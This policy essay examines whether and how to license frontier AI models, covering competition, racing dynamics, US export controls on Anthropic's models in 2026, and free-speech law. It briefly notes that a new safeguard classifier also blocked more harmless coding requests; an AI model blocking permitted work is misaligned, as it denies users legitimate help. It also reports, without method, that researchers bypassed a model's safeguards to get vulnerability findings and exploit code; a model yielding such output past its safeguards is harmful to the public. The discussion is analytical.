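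Models also change faster than regulators usually work. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. If the regulator took ten months to review each one, as the FDA aims to with most drugs, Anthropic might train half a dozen more before getting a decision on the first. Rules take even longer to write, and the NRC needed about seven years to produce its new licensing route for advanced reactors. Mark and Scher support requiring approval for AI but warn that American rulemaking procedures may be too slow to keep up. Congress could write the main duties into law and let the regulator update its tests through guidance, but developers would then be less certain which tests they had to pass.

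A long review also does less good if similar models become available elsewhere. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. So holding back a closed model for ten months would protect the public from its hacking ability for only part of that time, unless the rules also covered open-weight models.

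A regulator would probably find it harder to recruit people with the right expertise than to hire enough people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four studies of that size each year at each of five developers would take about 20 full-time people, far fewer than the 1,300 specialists the FAA uses for aircraft. But those people would have to know enough to challenge AI developers, who also want to hire them.

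### False assurance and forced evidence

The METR study also shows that outside testers can demand little. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR's researchers could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mother Jones contrasts such arrangements with the independence of bank examiners.

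A licensing regulator could demand all of a developer's safety evidence, keep trade secrets confidential and refuse a licence to any developer that withheld something. Much of the evidence would be useful even if the tests were poor, because officials would learn what developers knew about their own models. A disclosure law could produce most of the same evidence, but it would not delay a model's release until officials had it.

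However, people may trust a licence more than the tests justify. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 60 of them but also wrongly reject 90 of the 900 safe ones. Forty dangerous models then reach customers instead of 100. But if customers give each model two and a half times as much access to sensitive systems because it is licensed, the expected harm could be as high as without licensing, and the country would also have lost 90 useful models.

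The regulator can limit this misplaced trust by making each licence narrow. It could name in the licence the version, tools and uses that the tests covered, and require a new decision when the developer changes any of them. It could also publish the failure rates that the tests could not rule out. Customers would then have less reason to assume that a model licensed to write software under supervision may also run a power station.

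## Would licensing protect the largest AI companies from competition?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked American senators for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards. Companies rarely ask for a law requiring them to get permission to operate, and critics suspected that the two companies expected to benefit from licensing.

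The objection is strongest if everyone involved is sincere. The leading developers understand the technology better than officials do, so officials need their help to write the safety standard. The standard ends up resembling what those developers already do, and meeting it costs them little. A newcomer has to build the same security, testing and legal teams before it has any customers, and its investors must put in money without knowing whether the regulator will grant a licence. The licence then keeps competitors out, which is what Stigler thought most industries wanted from regulation.

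### Who has objected, and to what

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) called the companies' lobbying for licences a form of regulatory capture. They predicted that if it succeeded, the companies would have even more influence, because they could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. They also thought governments could not enforce a licence, because training was rapidly becoming cheaper. Training the open model Falcon had taken 384 chips two months, and they put the cost at under $1m.

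These two claims are hard to combine, because a licence that everyone evades protects nobody from competition. Both can be true only if honest rivals obey the law and dangerous people ignore it. Most licensing proposals were also not aimed at models like Falcon. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100m to train.

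The AI researcher Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a licensing board might itself become "the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who could build the world's most powerful technology. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that an agency regulating a single industry shares that industry's interest in avoiding disruption, and that companies that help design the first rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs.

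In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine whether each proposed rule fits the harm it is meant to prevent and whether it conflicts with other goals. One Senate bill, for example, would have required licenses only for companies with very many users, although OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. They expect licensing to conflict with competition because established companies can bear the cost more easily, and they think it threatens competition more than disclosure or registration would.

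Guha and colleagues show that licensing could concentrate the AI market, without estimating by how much. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries. They cite a median cost of $1.1bn to bring a new drug to market, but that includes research a company would have to do even if nobody required approval.

Critics revived the argument in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging companies and governments to slow AI progress until safety work could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. By December it had sold them, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicted that onerous rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle".

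These critics want very different things. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf argues that the outside monitors Amodei proposed are too weak. Bank examiners matter, he says, because the government can punish a bank, and the monitors had no such power behind them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Suspicion of the companies' motives therefore cannot settle whether the rules should be stricter or looser.

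Those motives also have a more charitable explanation. A company that delays a model by six weeks for safety loses customers to rivals that don't. If the law makes everyone wait, the company loses far fewer. The National argues that AI companies seem to believe in the risks they describe, and also want common rules so that no company is put at a disadvantage by being the only one to hold back.

A company that wants protection from competitors and one that sincerely wants safety rules might make the same public statements, so the details of their proposals are better evidence of their motives. Anthropic's own bill of June 2026 has thresholds for revenue and research spending that would exempt most start-ups but not Anthropic, which does not fit a plan to keep start-ups out. It fits better with a plan to hinder growing rivals, because the rule would reach them just as they became large enough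 to be a threat.

### A $20m licence

Suppose getting a licence costs $20m, mostly for testing, security and lawyers, whatever the size of the project. That is 2% of a $1bn project and 40% of a $50m one. If both developers expected a 20% profit on their spending before the cost of the licence, the large one would still make $180m. The small one would lose $10m instead of making $10m, so it would not start.

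Waiting also costs money. Licences and a pause delayed Larkfield, an invented developer, by 19 weeks. A start-up that spends $1m a week on salaries and rent would need another $19m to survive such a delay, while a large company could move its staff to other products.

The simplest remedy is a high threshold. If only projects above $200m need a licence, a developer with a $50m project pays no licensing costs and gains a small advantage over its larger rivals. The threshold would cause a modest distortion, since a developer planning a $210m project might cut it to $199m to avoid the licence.

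The threshold becomes harder to manage as training gets cheaper. Suppose the law sets it at 10^26 FLOP, which costs $200m today, and the price of computation falls by 30% a year. After four years, the same amount of computation costs $48m. A developer spending $50m on training would then need a licence, although its model would probably be far behind the frontier.

Meanwhile, if the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as earlier sections assumed, after four years a developer could match today's threshold model with about one-eightieth of the computation, for roughly $600,000. That developer would not need a licence. The unchanged threshold would burden small companies and miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

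Raising the threshold every year would spare the small companies but miss even more of these models, and lowering it would do the reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a compute threshold could provide a delay of a few years at most. That may still be worthwhile if society uses the time to prepare for models whose spread it cannot stop.

A threshold based on revenue and spending avoids some of this, since cheaper chips alone do not push a company over it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes a 2026 bill that would require full licensing only for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The first analysis he saw concluded that the bill would not kill open models, but warned that the regulator could change the thresholds.

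Making developers liable for misuse instead of licensing them might not help small developers either. Howard argued in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024) that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable when people misused the tools, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight developers could not meet the conditions on Larkfield's release, however much they spent. Those conditions, such as checking some customers' identities and suspending features when necessary, depend on the model running on the developer's own computers. A law that imposed them on every developer would amount to a ban on powerful open-weight models.

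Such a ban would remove some of the strongest competition the large companies face. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so giving it away benefits users enormously and lets other companies improve it. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control. Howard also makes a safety argument, that most people are not criminals, and that if experts in hacking and biological weapons everywhere could study the best models, they would find more dangers and defences than the staff of a few companies.

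More than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter in 2026 supporting open-weight AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. These companies have commercial interests too. For example, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising, and that it had started too late to compete with the best closed models.

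The case against exempting open models is that they may be the most dangerous, since users can remove the safeguards and don't have to install corrections. An exemption would also let any developer that expected to be refused a license easily avoid the law by publishing its model instead of selling access to it.

Astral Codex Ten expects the government to ban powerful open models eventually but would not ask for a ban now. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some warning. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median bioterrorist attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI would probably make attacks slightly worse before it made them much worse, so a small disaster would prompt the government to act before a large one happened.

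That argument depends on the first disaster being small, and on the models people have already downloaded being unable to cause a bigger one, because a ban would not remove them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that attempts at bioterrorism are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

A regulator could instead judge an open model as an attacker would use it, by having testers retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then measure what it could do. If it still had no severely dangerous abilities, the developer could publish it without a duty to monitor users. Anthropic has said it supports open models without dangerous capabilities, which is roughly this standard. But the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so the best ones would soon fail this test.

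For hacking, the regulator could reduce this problem by making a developer wait. Software companies would use closed models to find and fix their own flaws first, and the developer could publish its weights a few months later. This would not work for biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take much longer to prepare than software fixes. (Whether people would simply download foreign models instead is a question for a later section.)

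### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people would see less competition as an advantage, because competing developers have a reason to skimp on safety to finish first, and having fewer of them might reduce that pressure. Keeley's work on banks also suggests that a protected company has more to lose from a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned the first of these ideas into a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

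A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning itself, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se to the team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

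se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that is more than 1.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Safety rises with μ, because a team gains little by skipping precautions when ability matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know only their own ability or know every team's ability. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 0.5. When μ = 1, the weakest possible team taking no precautions would tie with the strongest possible team taking every precaution, and when μ = 6, ability matters much more.

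| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, μ = 1: two teams | Five teams | μ = 6: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two, except when teams know only their own ability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. Real developers publish their test scores and study each other's products, so their situation is probably closest to the last row, where more teams always make disaster more likely.

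The model describes a single race with one winner, and leaves out customers who might avoid an unsafe product and small accidents that might make everyone more careful. More importantly for licensing, each team in the model chooses its own level of safety. If a regulator could force every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be no more than 10%, whether there were two teams or 50. If the regulator could not enforce that standard, limiting the number of teams would not make it better at judging those that remained.

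Reducing enmity can also lower the risk almost as much as capping the number of teams. In the last row with μ = 1, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. Keeping all five and halving the enmity to 0.25 lowers it to 45%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest merging teams, which would bring back the problem of concentration.

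### Is AI heading for monopoly anyway?

If AI is a natural monopoly, it will end up with very few developers whether or not governments license them. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that it tended strongly toward natural monopoly. Training is expensive, one model can serve many industries, and a developer can use what it learns from customers to improve its product. Chips and skilled engineers are also scarce, so a newcomer has to outbid the leaders for them.

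Only a year later, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. In comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model beat the fourth-ranked developer's best only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Prices had fallen so far that leading developers could barely cover the cost of running their models.

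None of this rules out a monopoly later, and Korinek and Vipra still think the economics favour concentration. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the market tips towards one firm once customer data improves a model quickly enough relative to how fast the data loses value. Alberto Romero wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. But the open models just behind theirs still limit what the two companies can charge for ordinary work.

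For a company trying to join the leaders, a $20m licence would add little to the cost of chips and engineers. Delay would matter more, since Larkfield's 19-week delay would have made xAI take about a quarter longer to catch up. Lower-cost developers behind the frontier have the most to lose from licensing, but they are also the easiest to exempt.

### Private power and state power

Even if having fewer developers made a race safer, it would create other dangers. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI learns to do nearly all mental work, the companies that control it could gain unprecedented political and economic power. Howard notes that people inside such a company can use the full model, while everyone else gets only a restricted service. Kapoor and Narayanan describe more ordinary problems that arise when thousands of applications rely on one model. Attackers can exploit a single flaw in all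 of them, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be rejected by every employer that uses it.

A licence can also give the state too much power. A government that decides each year whether three companies may release their products can ask for favours unrelated to safety, such as a chatbot that criticises ministers less. It would be harder to pressure 20 developers quietly. But having so few developers can also leave the regulator too weak. If hospitals and the army depend on one company's models, officials will hesitate to suspend its licence, even for serious violations.

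### Keeping a licence open to newcomers

The most important safeguard is not to cap the number of licences. The law should entitle every developer that meets the safety standard to a licence, and forbid the regulator from considering whether the market needs another developer. Incumbents then could not argue, as the airlines did for 40 years, that an applicant's service was unnecessary.

The regulator should also publish its criteria and deadlines, and explain any refusal. A newcomer could then estimate its chances before spending $50m, and a court could compare its treatment with that of a larger rival. Some test questions would have to stay secret, or developers would train their models to pass them. Guha and colleagues suggest trying "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under official supervision, before introducing a licence. This would let the regulator learn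 from small developers as well as large ones before it set the standard.

Fees could depend on the size of the project. Suppose ten developers have $1bn projects, five have $50m projects, and each review costs $20m. A fee of 2.9% of project spending would cover the $300m total, with the large developers paying about $29m each and the small ones about $1.5m. But this would help small developers only if the regulator did most of the testing itself, because a lower application fee is little help to a start-up that must spend $20m on its own evidence.

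Official testing would also address the complaint that AI developers are checked by organizations with ties to them. The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1bn over five years to evaluate it. Even an honest tester might be lenient with a client paying that much. If private firms did the testing, the regulator could choose them and pay them with money collected from all developers.

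Finally, a competition authority could review the system every few years. It would compare how long large and small applicants waited and how many of each the regulator refused, and it could recommend changes to the thresholds.

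## Did the United States begin to license AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its AI models, although the government had published no criteria for granting one. Anthropic withdrew the models for all users, and the government lifted the requirement less than three weeks later. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the full release of a model because officials asked it to.

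### A request and an executive order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. It let only selected partners use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were reportedly worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and said it was still discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

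The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the two sides were already on bad terms because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software unconditionally, and that relations had only recently begun to improve.

The administration had not settled on a policy. In May one official suggested safety reviews like an "FDA for AI", and his colleagues had to walk back the remark (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)). President Trump then postponed signing an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He signed a revised version on 2 June, less than two weeks later, according to The Washington Times (2026).

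The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without a supporting statute, and the order did not rely on one.

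But the disclaimer applies only to its own section of the order, and a later section preserves any powers that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department already had the power to control exports, and used it ten days later.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

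Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

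The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, because a website can guess which country a user is in but not her citizenship. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone.

The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company tested several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, and that they could all find the same flaws and write the same code. If that is right, the order removed Fable 5 because of something people could still do with its rivals.

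Anthropic was judging its own product, but it says that Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to both their foreign employees and its own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which makes sense because it went only to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

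By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for official tests. The second letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details, so outsiders cannot tell which promises Anthropic had to make to get the models back.

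### Why staff inside the United States needed a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could help a foreign military. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. BIS publishes lists of controlled items, so a company can normally look up its product before offering it to a customer abroad.

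BIS can also tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order to Anthropic took this form.

If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, export regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as sending it to India, because she could take what she learned home with her. A colleague from India who has become a permanent resident of the United States can see the same code without a licence.

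The rule fits an Anthropic employee who works directly with a model's weights, but it fits an ordinary user much less well because she gets answers to her questions without seeing the weights or the code. BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS did not already have that power.

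The government's best reply is probably that access to a model can leak technology. A foreign developer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the regulations do not treat a similar risk in ordinary software as a deemed export. A foreign person in the United States may receive object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

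Commerce's letter cited its powers to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that fear, but says nobody had used these grounds before to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

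On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to block the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. An article on Mondaq warned that other companies could easily face the same problem, because their software might automatically send a foreign employee's work to a controlled model without the employee logging in to it.

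### GPT-5.6 and the models after it

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, the administration reportedly cleared the model for broad release.

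In mid-July CNBC reported that the government would go further (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). People familiar with the plans said that a new White House programme to find and fix software flaws would also decide which companies could use new models early, and that developers would need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

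In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). In September, the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers, and on September 29 Trump and six companies signed an accord that was also voluntary.

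Commerce does not seem to have publicly imposed an export control on any later model by late November, but its letters are confidential, so it may have imposed others privately. After running its own tests, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently on its own initiative.

### Compared with a drug licence

The June controls lacked much of what makes a licence predictable. American drug law is a useful comparison because it also lets the government keep a product off the market.

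| Feature | Drug approval | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute written for drugs | General export powers, which Commerce had not used on an AI model before |
| Published criteria | Evidence that the drug is safe and effective | None for what made a model too dangerous |
| Expert assessment | FDA specialists examine the evidence before sale | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, but no formal assessment is known to have led to the order |
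| Reasons | The agency must give grounds for a refusal | None in the letter, though officials described their evidence verbally |
| Deadline | 180 days to approve the drug or offer a hearing, unless the applicant agrees to more | None for ending the restriction |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the courts | Negotiation, and a customer's lawsuit |

The order came after release, so it was closer to suspending a drug's approval than to refusing an application. Under drug law, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately if a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, but must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. A licensing law can therefore let officials act within hours and still make them defend the decision afterwards.

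Some of these protections exist for ordinary export licences, which officials must normally decide within 90 days or refer to the president. They were of little use to Anthropic, because Commerce brought the models back by narrowing the licence requirement and then dropping it, after talks that had no published timetable. Appeals are also weaker under export law than under drug law, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the general statute that lets courts review agency actions.

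The lack of an assessment is harder to excuse than the lack of a deadline. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Yet when the Amazon report arrived, nobody had agreed what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if every developer had to stop a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new frontier model releases would halt. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

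Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A regulator might weigh the four criteria differently, but with any published scale, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued using the same criteria.

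### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime. Dean Ball also calls it de facto licensing. The administration denies this, but its denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement, quoted by GovCon Wire, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

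The two companies' cases differed, however. The controls on Anthropic's models came close to meeting Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit. Commerce claimed a statutory power, and for 18 days it was unlawful to give foreigners access without the department's permission. That was a real licence requirement and more than a "de facto" one, although it covered only two models and only foreign users, and its legal basis was doubtful.

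The phrase fits OpenAI better. No law or order stopped the company from launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so the release depended on official consent only if OpenAI could not realistically refuse the government. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI could not refuse, because it had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models in an evening. That is plausible, but Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, either to keep good relations or because it shared the government's concern.

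Not all of the administration's critics think it was wrong to act. The Center for American Progress says the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. If officials believed that hundreds of millions of people had access to a dangerous hacking tool, waiting for Congress to write such a law would have been reckless. The order did reach Anthropic only three days after the models' release.

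But officials gave no written reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether that belief was reasonable or whether it was the real motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the government might have been trying to crush a company it disliked. There is no good evidence that it was. A duty to give reasons would protect companies from abuse by officials, and it would also protect officials who acted honestly from this suspicion.

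Secret lists of approved users could also be abused. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and refusing it to the other. Nobody has reported such favoritism, but it would be hard to detect without a published list or criteria.

Others objected to the restrictions themselves. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that holding back American models would undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). He repeated the warning in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The delays in June were too short to have helped Moonshot much, but a similar delay for every new model would do more harm.

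The government held up two models for less than three weeks each, which is not enough to show how it will treat the next one. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said that the order "could turn out to be a one-off" (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). The episode also doesn't show whether a proper licensing agency would have decided better, and nobody knows whether the order prevented any attack. An agency that had to hold a hearing first would have been slower to stop Fable 5, and if the Amazon technique had turned out to be dangerous, people might have used it in the meantime.

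BIS has since shown that it can restrict access to AI technology with a published rule. In November it issued one covering remote use of advanced chips by companies based in China and some other countries. The rule sets a numerical limit on how much computing power a data centre may provide to such companies before its chips need a licence, and it takes effect before the 60-day public comment period ends, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also avoids the main legal doubt about the June order, because the licence applies to the chips and not to the answers a user receives.

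Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for models by publishing the technical features that worry the government. Developers could then check a model against the rule before releasing it. That would be difficult while the National Security Agency's threshold stays classified.

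## Could an AI licensing law survive in court and be enforced abroad?

A company that was refused a licence for an AI model would probably sue. In the United States it could argue that the model is speech, that the regulator had no authority over it, or that officials had treated the company unfairly. Even if the law survived these arguments, the government would still have to deal with developers in countries that have no such law. *Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher, is the fullest guide to the legal questions, though the cases it cites do not always support its conclusions.

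### Is a model speech?

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" them. Under later rules, posting the code on a website that foreigners could read counted as exporting it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

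The judges called their holding narrow. They objected to a licence that applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and left refused applicants no way to appeal to a court. They did not hold that all software is speech, and in a footnote they expressed no opinion on object code, the form of software that computers run.

Mark and Scher miss this footnote. They say the court declined to protect object code, and they compare a model's weights to object code because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They therefore expect courts to protect the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the weights. The comparison is reasonable, but Bernstein's case supports it less than they claim. His lawyers won partly by collecting statements from experts who used source code to exchange ideas, and researchers who publish and study open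 weights could offer similar evidence. But the dissenting judge thought even source code was mainly a tool, since few people who received it wanted to read it, and a court could make that argument more strongly about weights.

The decision is also not binding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and the case went back to the trial judge, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein had no standing to sue. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

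Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, though not the model itself as a speaker. The First Amendment also protects readers, and the Supreme Court has sided with Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda. The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees with Mark and Scher in his article "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech". The Supreme Court had not settled the matter when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, and they sensibly advise legislators to assume that protection is strong.

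### Permission before publication

If a model or its output is speech, a release licence is a prior restraint, meaning the government blocks speech beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional but allow some with strict safeguards.

The safeguards come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). An exhibitor showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved the film but convicted him anyway, and the Court reversed the conviction. The table compares the Court's requirements with Maryland's law and with an AI licence copied from drug approval.

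| Requirement | Maryland's film law | AI licence copied from drug approval |
|---|---|---|
| The government must prove its case | The exhibitor had to persuade a court | The developer must show that the model is safe |
| Within a short fixed period, officials must grant the licence or go to court | No time limit, and the exhibitor had to sue | 180 days, and the developer has to sue |
| A court must reach a final decision promptly | No guarantee, and one film took six months | No guarantee |

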